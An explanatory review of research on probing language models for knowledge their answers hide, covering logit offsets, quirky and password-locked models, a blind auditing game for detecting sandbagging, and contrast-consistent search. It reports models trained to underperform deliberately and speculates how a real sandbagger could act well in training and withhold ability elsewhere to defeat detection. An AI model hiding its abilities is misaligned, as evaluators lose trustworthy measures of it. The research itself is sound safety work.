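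Zhao and colleagues found that the usual result was a simple shift in the output probabilities. With one prompt, answering "Positive" only when its probability reached 68%, instead of 50%, would have given an accuracy of 94%. To estimate the shift without labels, they replaced the text with "N/A" and found that GPT-3 still gave "Positive" a probability of 62%. They then rescaled the probabilities so that "N/A" gave each label the same probability, which improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

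The "N/A" method did not work on the logic questions, reaching only 55.9%. Estimates of the offset varied by two standard deviations across placeholders. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the offset in their task depends on the prompt's real content.

A habit of answering YES can appear before a model is trained to please human raters. The base version of the 0.6B model already had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations, while the base version of the 4B model had almost none. Comparing the base and later-trained versions doesn't establish whether that training makes the offset worse in small models, because the two versions respond differently to the same prompt format.

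### Three diagnoses and how to test for them

If a model's answers carry no information about what is true, comparing the margin with a probe helps to find out why:

| Diagnosis | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad threshold | high | high | one fitted number |
| Verdict missed by the output direction | near 0.5 | high | access to the activations |
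| No verdict | near 0.5 | near 0.5 | neither of these |

The 0.6B model had mainly a threshold problem, but its output direction was also imperfect, separating valid and invalid conclusions by 75% as much as the probe's direction did. In the 4B model, the two directions separated them equally well.

To check that the method doesn't always find hidden verdicts, the researchers also tried it on a task they expected to be too hard for the model. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes moves such as three units left and two units up. The model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. Every wrong position was the true endpoint of another question with the same number of moves, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe that saw only the position had an AUROC of exactly 0.500.

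The 0.6B model again always answered YES. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost no signal to find. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The method can therefore show when a signal is absent, and it detects a weak one when the model can do part of the task.

In these experiments, the shorter paths also come closest to showing a verdict that the output direction misses, but even there the probe's signal is modest. A low probe score is weaker evidence than a high one because a linear probe on a single position can miss information, as it did in Boppana and colleagues' study of reasoning models.

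One failure fits none of the three diagnoses. When the prompt asked for "B" if the premises supported the conclusion and "A" otherwise, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid arguments backwards. The margin separated valid from invalid arguments almost completely, but moving the threshold left accuracy near 50%. Reversing the answers would fix this, but discovering that would require a few labelled questions.

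### What remains for the probe

The probe's advantage over the margin was much smaller in the larger models:

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of freely written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when choosing only between YES and NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

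Villuri and colleagues found a probe lead of 0.076 for the 0.6B model and 0.008 for the 8B model, where the 95% confidence interval barely excludes zero. Model size may not explain the whole drop. In the smallest model, the probe read the activation at the answer token, one position after the model computes the margin, so it benefited from some extra computation. In the larger models, it read the activation at the last token of the question.

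The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's for a reason unrelated to the threshold. In 113 of its 1,200 responses, it wrote neither YES nor NO. Choosing the word with the higher logit scored 94.3%, and fitting a threshold added nothing. The researchers count this as a successful repair, but the improvement came from using the logits instead of the written text.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) describes a similar failure. Switching a model to its thinking mode cut the accuracy of its final answers from 29.1% to 12.8%, while the AUROC of a probe for errors hardly changed. When a probe does much better than the written answers, the gap may therefore be due to a formatting problem.

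A small difference in AUROC can still matter on the questions a model gets wrong. The 4B model made 82 errors, and the probe gave the right verdict on 52 of them (63.4%). Overall, the probe was right 95.0% of the time and the model 93.2%. These figures imply that always trusting the probe over the model would correct 52 answers but introduce about 30 new errors.

### What the visible text gives away

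A probe's score may also reflect information that anyone could get by reading the text. To test for this, researchers train and test a text-only baseline, a predictor that is given the visible text but no activations, on the same items as the probe. Only the probe's improvement over this baseline counts as evidence that the activations contain something extra.

On the logic questions, measuring how many words the conclusion shared with the premises gave an AUROC of 0.759, well below the probe's 0.964. But a stricter check suggests that the probe was detecting more than logical validity. With the premises removed from the prompt, a probe on the activations still reached 0.817. Nobody can judge validity without seeing the premises, so many of the invalid conclusions must have sounded implausible on their own.

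This was mostly a problem with negated conclusions, where the probe reached 0.933 without the premises. When the invalid conclusion only swapped the roles of two things, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model was evidently relating the conclusion to the premises in those cases.

Text-only baselines did better still when the models wrote conclusions and the probes had to predict whether these were correct. Villuri and colleagues built a baseline from ten features of the written answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looks complete. When two other language models judged correctness, the baseline reached an AUROC of 0.947 for the 4B model, and the probe reached 0.818. Under a more lenient standard of correctness, the scores were 0.970 and 0.837. The baseline did well because these models often failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion,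 so wrong answers were usually recognizable from their form.

The way researchers label answers as correct can make a probe look better than it is. Keyword overlap marked 15.7% of answers as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on an answer's wording, so a probe or anything else that responds to wording will predict them well.

This is not reason enough to dismiss every probe for written answers. Many of the answers in Orgad and colleagues' study were short facts. A wrong capital city looks much like a right one, so counting words won't help tell them apart.

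Results from other tasks vary, partly because the baselines differ. In *HARISSA* (2026), a classifier trained on the question text did worse than the probe on every task. It reached an AUROC of 0.74 on a set of difficult reasoning problems but only 0.53 on medical exam questions, where success depends on whether the model knows a particular fact. Choo and colleagues also found that probes clearly outperformed text classifiers when requests were worded misleadingly.

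*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that activations added at most about three percentage points to the accuracy of predicting whether an answer was right. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) compared a probe with a language model trained to read the same unfinished answers. The probe had an AUROC of 0.758 and the trained model 0.770, which is no reliable difference. A probe that beats a simple word count may therefore be no better than a language model trained to read the text.

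Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. On a standard evaluation, probes reading a different model's activations did about as well as probes reading the model's own. Much of what such probes detect is probably how hard the question is for language models in general.

### How far this explains hidden knowledge

Villuri and colleagues claim that most of what earlier studies called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Their evidence is narrow. The tasks were synthetic and in English, the largest model had 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests used natural factual questions. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a reply. But two studies from August 2026 made similar comparisons on other tasks, and both found that the logits explain only part of the gap.

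Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, asked models to label statements as true, false or unknown. On artificial logic problems with unfamiliar vocabulary, Qwen3.5-9B chose "unknown" for 999 of 1,000 problems that were evenly split among the three labels. They then added one constant to the score for "true" and another to the score for "false", chosen so that each label came up about equally often, and accuracy rose from 33% to 60%. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of deductions written in ordinary English, it rose from 33% to 68%, and 25 unlabelled examples were enough to find suitable constants.

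The offsets closed only about half of the gap on the artificial problems, where a probe reached 83%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the probe's training on labelled examples, which the offsets did not use.

The scoring method also partly caused the original collapse, because it added up the log-probabilities of every token in a fixed string, such as "true" followed by a closing tag. Scoring only the first token of each label gave 57% without any correction. The offsets did not reliably help two models from the older Pythia family, so a low score doesn't always hide a good ranking.

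*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested whether five models that take recorded speech as input could tell if a speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. For each model and each of two sets of recordings, it compared the model's answers with a rule fitted to the four answer logits and a probe fitted to the whole activation at the same position. On average, the answers were right 47% of the time, the fitted rule 57% and the probe 75%. Even with labelled examples to fit the rule, only about a third of the gap between the answers and the probe was recoverable from the logits.

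Phi-4-MM, one of the five, is the clearest example of the output direction missing information in the activations. On one set of recordings, the model's answers were right 28% of the time, the fitted rule 35% and the probe 72%. This extra information could be about the sound of the voice, without the model having reached a verdict on the speaker's emotion. When Peng and Nuchged replaced part of it with activations from another recording, the answers rarely changed.

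The gap is smaller on ordinary multiple-choice tests of knowledge. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) compared probes with the answers of two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. On knowledge tests such as MMLU, the probes were at most 3.4 percentage points more accurate than the answers, and sometimes slightly less accurate. The probes' lead was about 20 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and 29 points for Llama-3.1-8B on questions about age from BBQ, a test of social bias.

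Park and colleagues attribute the gap to a mismatch between the directions that encode the right answer and those that encode the model's choice. An offset against the answer "undetermined" could explain part of the gap just as well. This is the right answer to about half of the BBQ questions, but Llama chose it only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Comparing the probes with the final answers cannot separate the two explanations. Fitting an offset for "undetermined" first would show how much of the probes' lead remains.

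A bad threshold can't produce the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure, K, depends only on the order of the scores.

In the Volvo example, P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", 0.94 for "BMW" and 0.93 for "Volvo". Gemma would have accepted all four, much as Qwen3-0.6B accepted every conclusion, but here the ranking was also poor. Only five of the eight correct–incorrect pairs were in the right order, and no threshold would accept both correct names and reject both of these wrong ones.

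Their results do agree with those of Villuri and colleagues on one point: the output can contain much more information than a model's first answer shows. For every model and type of fact, P(True) ranked candidates better than the probability of generating them did. When asked directly, Llama could often identify a correct answer that it was unlikely to generate, which is also why the probe's lead for Llama was so small.

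A fairer comparison would also train the model on the labelled examples that the probe learns from. In a talk about *Cognitive Dissonance*, a paper on disagreements between probes and answers, one of the researchers said that when they trained the model itself on examples from the same dataset, its answers tended to beat the probe. The speaker concluded that a probe's higher accuracy probably does not reveal latent knowledge. The result weakens the case for latent knowledge in any study that trains only the probe, but it can't rule out such knowledge, because the training may have taught the model things it did not know before.

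## Models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Researchers usually have to argue about how much a model knows when its activations and answers disagree, because they have no list of its knowledge to check against. They can avoid part of this argument by creating the disagreement themselves, training a model to answer correctly when the prompt contains one cue and wrongly when it contains another. They can then score any method by how much of the model's performance under the first cue it recovers without that cue.

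A "model organism" is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a fault. The name comes from the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. "Quirky" models give wrong answers to questions they can answer correctly. Password-locked models do a task badly unless the prompt contains a password.

### Recovering answers that quirky models don't give

Mallen and colleagues trained what they called quirky models to answer correctly for Alice and wrongly for Bob. They made 96 by fine-tuning (further training) each of eight existing models on each of 12 sets of two-option questions. In one set, Bob says a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, which is right for Oslo and wrong for Sydney. Reversing Bob's answers would therefore correct the Sydney answer but make the Oslo answer wrong.

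Training the probes only on Alice prompts and testing them on Bob prompts simulates the situation of an evaluator who can collect reliable labels only where the model is truthful. In the hardest version, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

The measure of success was the share of a gap in AUROC that a probe recovers:

share = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

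The study scores a probing method by how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling it closes. The floor is the AUROC, measured against the correct answers, of a probe trained on Bob's answers. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. On the hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best probing method reached 0.79, which gives the study's headline result of 75%. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, the figure was 89%.

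That method read the activations twice, once with each of the two possible answers added to the prompt, and fitted a linear probe to both sets together. On hard questions, it recovered 92% of the gap for hemispheres and 88% for multiplication, but only 49% for subtraction and 40% for science questions. The share was negative for a task about capital cities, but that figure is almost meaningless because it comes from dividing by a very small gap. The models had barely learned Bob's rule on that task, so the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93.

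Probes on late layers generalized less well than those on middle layers because they sometimes switched to tracking Bob's answer when the prompt changed. The late layers still contained information about the correct answer, since a probe trained on correct labels in Bob's prompts had an AUROC of 0.862 at the final layer, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice's prompts. But a direction learned from Alice's prompts no longer found that information reliably.

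An evaluator could not pick the best layer by testing on untruthful answers, because recognizing those answers is the problem to be solved. Mallen and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that needs only the truthful prompts. It picks the earliest layer whose margin above an AUROC of 0.5 is at least 95% of the best layer's margin. If the best layer reaches 0.90, the rule picks the first layer at 0.88 or above.

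Varying the wording of the prompts hurt some probes much more than others. For Mistral 7B, one of the larger models, the best method recovered 87% of the gap when all questions in a set followed one template and 83% when they followed a mixture of ten or more. An unsupervised probe, which looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite verdicts, recovered 67% with one template and 0% with the mixture.

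It is not fully clear whether these probes track the truth or the answer Alice's prompts called for, because the two were the same in training.

### Detecting Bob without any examples of Bob

Besides probes for the truth, Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector. It is trained on activations from the model's truthful answers and flags activations that differ from them, so it needs no examples of untruthful answers.

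For each question, they collected the outputs of the probes at every layer into one list, x. From Alice's easy questions, they calculated the average list, μ, and a table of how the entries vary together, Σ. The anomaly score of a new question is its Mahalanobis distance from the average:

d = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single probe, the distance is the number of standard deviations between the probe's output and its mean. If the output averages 2 on Alice's easy questions with a standard deviation of 0.5, an output of 3.5 has a distance of 3. With many probes, the formula also accounts for how outputs from neighbouring layers tend to rise and fall together.

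The best versions of the detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. But a detector also needs a threshold, and Mallen and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that choosing one may be difficult. A detector fitted on easy questions may score all hard questions as unusual, including those the model answers truthfully, and a threshold based on the easy questions would then flag nearly every hard one.

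The 0.95 also depended partly on the names. Every truthful prompt contained "Alice", so a detector could do well by responding to the change of name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that cued correct answers and 16 that cued wrong ones. They fitted the detectors on easy questions with four of the names that cued correct answers, then tested them on hard questions with the other twelve and twelve that cued wrong answers. On Mistral 7B, this made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

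They tried many kinds of detector, and no single one worked across both models and all tasks. These are AUROCs averaged over the detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some of the low scores arose because Llama never properly learned to answer differently for the two groups of names on three of the tasks, so the detectors had nothing to find. It did learn to do this on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection there was also close to guessing. The population task had another problem, because the correct answer was yes on the easy questions and no on the hard ones. Truthful answers to hard questions would also have looked unusual, much as Mallen and colleagues had feared.

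The detectors did about as well when the mistaken rule happened to give the right answer as when it gave a wrong one. For one common detector on Mistral, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.79, respectively. The detectors could have picked up the use of a different rule, whatever answer it gave, but the results would fit equally well if they picked up the kind of name in the prompt.

Johnston and colleagues' criticism applies less to the probes for truth. Those probes were trained to separate true from false among prompts that all contained "Alice", so detecting the name could not have helped them. Some of the 0.95 seems to be an artefact of the name, but the 89% is not, though it may still be specific to simple tasks and a simple cue.

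### Locking a skill behind a password

Quirky models choose between two answers, so researchers can't use them to test whether a hidden ability to write programs or solve long problems is recoverable. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to such abilities in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contains a password and to perform like a much weaker model when it doesn't.

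They define a model as exhibiting a capability if it does the task well on a representative set of inputs, and as possessing the capability if some reasonable prompt would get it to do so. A prompt that supplies the skill is not reasonable. For example, it is reasonable to ask a model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but not to give it a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from an evaluator who does not know a prompt that brings it out.

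Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the locked skills by fine-tuning the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematical problems, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. One worked example can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of this improvement must have come from ability the model already had.

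MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. The answer in each example is only a letter, which carries little information and is easy to memorize.

The quality of the demonstrations limited how well the locked models performed after training. Models trained on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, outperformed it but often did much worse than they did with the password. Adding more examples from Llama 7B did not close the gap. Evaluators who can't produce good answers themselves may therefore underestimate a model even after fine-tuning it.

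Evaluators who can recognize a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its successful attempts. This recovered most of the performance on coding, but it did much worse on mathematics when the locked model's answers were so poor that there were hardly any successes to reward.

Training on one part of a locked area usually unlocked the rest, sometimes even parts with a different password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked ones. An evaluator who doesn't know which skills a model is hiding may train it on the wrong subject.

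Later studies have tried to unlock models by changing their activations instead of their weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports a method that needs only about 40 pairs of examples, where each pair has activations from an honest run and a sandbagging run. For the eleven password-locked models among those tested, the honest activations came from prompts with the password, which a real evaluator would not have. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) points out that an evaluator with the password would not need an elicitation method. Its alternative is to write the opening of the model's response, which restores some of the hidden ability, and to use those runs in place of honest ones.

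### A blind test with five models

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. Evaluators of a new model would first have to find out whether it was hiding anything. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well evaluators could do this. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the non-profit FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

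A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to say which of them were sandbagging and on which evaluations. The blue team did not know how many models were sandbagging or how the red team had trained them. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least ten percentage points higher with a password than without it on at least one evaluation. The benign models could behave oddly, but their scores could not be more than five points below those of the models they came from.

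The evaluations covered reasoning, programming, graduate-level science, tic-tac-toe and "capture the flag", in which a model uses computer tools to find a hidden piece of text. Both sandbagging models were based on Llama-3.3-70B. One, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks, scoring 75% on the reasoning test without its password and 90% with it. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture the flag, scoring 28% without its password and 41% with it.

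The blue team first had 160 person-hours, in which its members could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models. They could use a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, as a trusted reference, but could not compare the five models with one another, since a real evaluator would usually have only one. After each phase, they stated how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging:

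| Model | What it was | After phase one | After phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbagged on capture the flag; same habits as Baobab | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign; overused double negatives and repeated answer options | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign; sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign; a copy of the trusted reference, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

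In the first phase, the team was right only about Oak. Its report said that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but dropped its correct verdict on Oak. The mistake about Yew is perhaps the most instructive, because Yew was in effect the same model that the team already trusted. The team expected Yew to be more capable and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

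One and then two correct verdicts out of five are hard to interpret as rates, because coin tosses would get one or fewer right about 19% of the time and two or fewer half the time. The stated probabilities were probably also exaggerated, since winning required giving every sandbagger at least 90%. The game is more informative as a way to find out how detection methods fail, which is how Taylor and colleagues treat it.

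### Probes in the auditing game

During the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on transcripts and on whether unusual prompts improved a model's scores. It also trained linear probes for deception, which were more accurate than either method. To get training data, the team told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character and followed the instruction with a statement about the world. The probe learned to distinguish activations under the honest prompts from those under the dishonest ones. The team then averaged the probe's scores over the tokens of each evaluation transcript.

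The probes worked on Cedar. Its deception scores on many of the evaluations were higher than both its scores on ordinary chats and those of the reference model. No other model's scores rose as consistently.

After the game, when the researchers could use the password, they found that Cedar's probe scores were higher without it than with it. The scores without it were also higher than those of the original Llama-3.3-70B. Because a probe might simply respond to wrong answers, the researchers controlled for whether each answer was right, and both differences remained.

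Tic-tac-toe was an exception, because the scores tended to be higher in games that Cedar played correctly than in games where it blundered. The probe had detected something that usually accompanied Cedar's sandbagging, but it evidently did not measure the sandbagging move by move.

The probes had three problems on the other models. One was that their scores jumped at harmless habits in Baobab and Oak, namely double negatives and repeated answer options, perhaps because phrases full of "not" resemble the false statements and denials of a dishonest character. The team could see which words raised the scores but had no clean way to subtract their effect and check whether anything suspicious remained.

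On Oak, the final-layer probe also failed. Its scores followed no interpretable pattern and were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password. The team caught this failure during the game. As a check, it had instructed the models to underperform, and on Oak the probe's scores did not rise as performance fell. The team therefore ignored that probe, so it avoided a false conclusion but had no usable evidence from it.

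The third problem was the baseline. A raw probe score means little by itself, because every model needs its own probe and the scores have no common zero. The team therefore compared each model's scores on the evaluations with its scores on a small set of harmless conversations, but the difference depends on which conversations are used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model averages 2.0 on the evaluations and 1.2 on these conversations, a difference of 0.8 that looks suspicious. If a broader set of conversations averages 1.9, the difference shrinks to 0.1 with the same model and probe.

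Something like this happened with Maple, a benign model. Its scores were high relative to the small set, which added to the team's suspicion of it. The scores no longer stood out when the researchers later used a larger and more varied set.

A better baseline would only partly solve the problem. The ideal comparison for Cedar was Cedar answering the same questions with its password, which only the red team had. Without it, an evaluator needs text on which the model is certainly not sandbagging, but the safest choices, such as casual chats, are the least like a difficult science test. If the scores differ, the evaluator can't tell how much of the difference comes from the change of subject. And if the model's activations also look deceptive on the supposedly harmless text, the baseline will be too high and the evaluator will miss the sandbagging.

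The blue team had some evidence that its probes worked, but not enough to trust them over the transcripts. Taylor and colleagues think the team would have made somewhat better predictions if it had followed the probes. They also think that looking more closely at which words raised the scores could have given the team more confidence, though it would not have come close to proof.

#### Training a probe on sandbagging itself

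Deception is broader than sandbagging, so the researchers wondered whether a more specific probe would do better. After the game, they trained probes on transcripts from the small reference model, which had been told to underperform in some and not in others. They used this model because they had no set of answers on which they could assume an untrusted model was honest.

The results were no better overall. Cedar scored higher than the reference model on capture the flag and tic-tac-toe, but not on the reasoning test, even though it was sandbagging there too. Oak consistently scored lower than the reference model, so any threshold low enough to flag Oak would also have flagged the reference model. Oak's password made no difference.

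The researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that express an activation as a sum of a few learned features, many of which people can label. One feature, labelled as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be wrong, was more active in Cedar during evaluations than in harmless chats. But its strength corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar sandbagged on a task.

The original Llama-3.3-70B would also have looked suspicious on this kind of evidence. Its most active feature during the evaluations had a label about refusing unethical requests, although the evaluations contained no explicit refusals. Someone expecting sandbagging could easily have read this feature as a sign of it.

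### Why one demonstration restored performance but made a poor detector

In the second phase, the blue team used the approach that had worked for Greenblatt and colleagues. For each evaluation, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on one transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly. It then measured how much the suspect model's score on the evaluation improved.

This fully restored Cedar's performance on the tasks the team tried. The improvement was also larger the more Cedar had been holding back, so the team raised its estimate from 25% to 96%. The team ran out of time to try this on capture the flag, the one task on which Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by 35 points.

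As a way to remove sandbagging, then, a single demonstration worked on both models. As a way to detect it, the method had a basic weakness, because an improvement can come from three sources:

improvement = ability the model was withholding + ability that the original prompt failed to bring out + anything the training taught

Only the first part of the improvement comes from sandbagging, but the evaluator sees only the total, and benign models can improve through the other two. Baobab gained ten points on the graduate-level science test, so the team continued to suspect it. The trusted reference also gained ten points on some reasoning tasks, which made the team less confident in the whole method.

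Tic-tac-toe is a clear case of the third source. The opponent always makes the same replies, so a model can memorize the winning moves from one demonstration and repeat them in every game. After training, most models won or drew nearly every time, whether or not they had been sandbagging.

An evaluator who took Oak's 35-point improvement as withheld ability would have been right that Oak was sandbagging but would have overestimated how much ability it was hiding. Oak's password raised its score from 28% to 41%, a gain of 13 points, so most of the improvement went beyond what the password unlocked. A gain of 35 points would take Oak to about 63%, which is also above the original Llama-3.3-70B's score of 56%.

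The team also kept whichever stage of training gave the highest score. This is sensible for finding the most a model can do, but for detection it inflates every model's improvement, because scores vary by chance and the highest of several tends to be partly luck.

Training a model on one task and testing it on another might have helped to show where an improvement came from, assuming that removing a general habit of sandbagging would raise scores on many tasks at once. Training Cedar on a science question raised its capture-the-flag score by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. But the reference model also improved on reasoning after training on a programming example, so improvement on other tasks did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

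Oak did not improve at capture the flag after training on reasoning or programming, and the team wrongly concluded that it was not sandbagging. This failure is less surprising given that Oak was not sandbagging on reasoning or programming, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training on demonstrations from an unlocked subject does little for performance on a locked one.

According to the later analysis, the team would probably have caught Oak and cleared Yew with more time, but would still have had trouble with Baobab. The difficulty is that a test for hidden ability will also find some in honest models, because poor prompts and unhelpful habits leave many of them performing below their best.

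Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it is useful in evaluations of dangerous capabilities, which mainly measure what a model could do. If training on correct demonstrations also improves a benign model, the evaluator still gets a better estimate of its ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers look into such training before these evaluations, even if they don't suspect sandbagging.

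That advice depends on having a correct demonstration. Nobody can write one for an unsolved, open-ended research problem, and training a reasoning model on another model's transcripts may disrupt the way it reasons. Developers would still need detection even with better elicitation. If a developer finds that a model is deliberately hiding its abilities, it learns something about how far to trust the model on everything else that it couldn't learn from a higher test score alone.

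### Trained cues and natural underperformance

The main weakness of all these experiments is that the models were deliberately trained to underperform. A password-locked model can follow a very simple rule and perform badly whenever the password is missing. If a model came to underperform without such training, the causes might be spread over many features of the situation, and there might be no single mechanism to reverse.

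Trained-in cues are probably unusually easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues' main models learned a skill well before they learned to hide it, so the skill may have remained easy to recover. To test this, they trained small models on an artificial task and locked some of them from the start. Those models could still be unlocked with few examples, but they needed two to four times as much data as models locked afterwards. This suggests that success with the usual kind of locked model overstates how easy elicitation is.

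The training method may also affect how much knowledge a probe can recover. On hard questions, Mallen and colleagues' best probe recovered 76% of the gap when they fine-tuned their quirky models by training only a small set of added weights, and 69% when they changed all the weights.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that success against models that stop withholding knowledge so easily is weak evidence that an elicitation method works. They say a useful test model should withhold only what its overseer would also miss, keep withholding it under pressure, and show that it still has the knowledge.

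A model that underperformed for reasons of its own might resist training in ways that a password-locked model can't. It could do well whenever it seemed to be in training and underperform elsewhere. Under reinforcement learning, it could avoid good answers so consistently that there was nothing to reward. Both strategies would defeat the methods that worked on Cedar and Oak, and neither model had any reason to try them.

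In other respects, natural sandbagging might be easier to catch. The red team trained Cedar and Oak directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to work out when to do it. A model without such training might have to reason about whether it was being tested and how badly to do, and this reasoning could show up in its chain of thought. It might also represent its own behaviour as deception more clearly than Cedar did, which would help a deception probe. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility, but also note that a real sandbagger might not represent its underperformance as deliberate at all.

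The faults in quirky models resemble deception even less. Bob's answers come from a mistaken rule about longitude or first digits, and the training gives the model no reason to mislead anyone. Johnston and colleagues tried a probe trained to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, adapting a method that had worked well on models with hidden malicious behaviour. On their quirky Mistral models, its average AUROC was only 0.64.

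Comparing trained cues with natural ones, which no researcher set out to train in, would settle some of this, but few natural cases are well documented. Greenblatt and colleagues mention one from 2022, in which some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated.

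## What a probe's training examples allow it to measure

Mallen and colleagues trained their probes on prompts where the correct answer was also the answer the prompt called for, so a probe could have scored perfectly by reading either. Most training sets for "truth probes" have a similar problem. A probe learns whatever separates its true examples from its false ones, and the true ones may also sound more familiar, match what most people believe, or contain fewer words like "not".

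### Contrast-consistent search

Part of the difficulty is that people supply the labels and make mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the logical constraint that the answer to a clear yes/no question can't be both yes and no.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". They then train a linear probe to minimize this loss, averaged over all the questions:

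loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) and p(no) are the probe's scores for the two texts. The first term is zero when the scores add up to one. A probe that gives 0.5 to everything would also make this term zero, so the second term penalizes pairs in which neither score is close to zero. Scores of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.1² + 0.2² = 0.05. Two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25, and two scores of 0.9 have a loss of 0.8² + 0.9² = 1.45. To answer the question, the probe averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). With 0.9 and 0.2 this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes.

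The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction stands for "true", because a perfect truth probe and its exact opposite both have zero loss. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after the researchers moved the threshold so that both answers came up equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, the prompts began with several wrongly answered questions. These had little effect on most models, but they lowered the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8% on the same model. CCS was therefore an early method of reading activations that stayed accurate when a model's answers got worse, though this was clear in only one model.

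### Arbitrary features can satisfy the loss

Burns and colleagues assumed that few features besides truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes/no property of the questions is consistent in this way too. For example, a probe could answer yes to every question that contains the letter z and no to every other question. It would give the "Yes" text 1 and the "No" text 0 if the question contains a z, and do the reverse if it doesn't. The two scores always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero.

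Using a slightly corrected version of the loss, they also proved that for any imperfect CCS probe and any other set of answers, there is a probe with the same loss that gives those answers. Neither proof shows that a linear probe can express such a rule or that training would find it, so the researchers ran experiments to see what training finds.

In one experiment, CCS was supposed to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The accuracy of CCS on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. In many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, CCS perfectly separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

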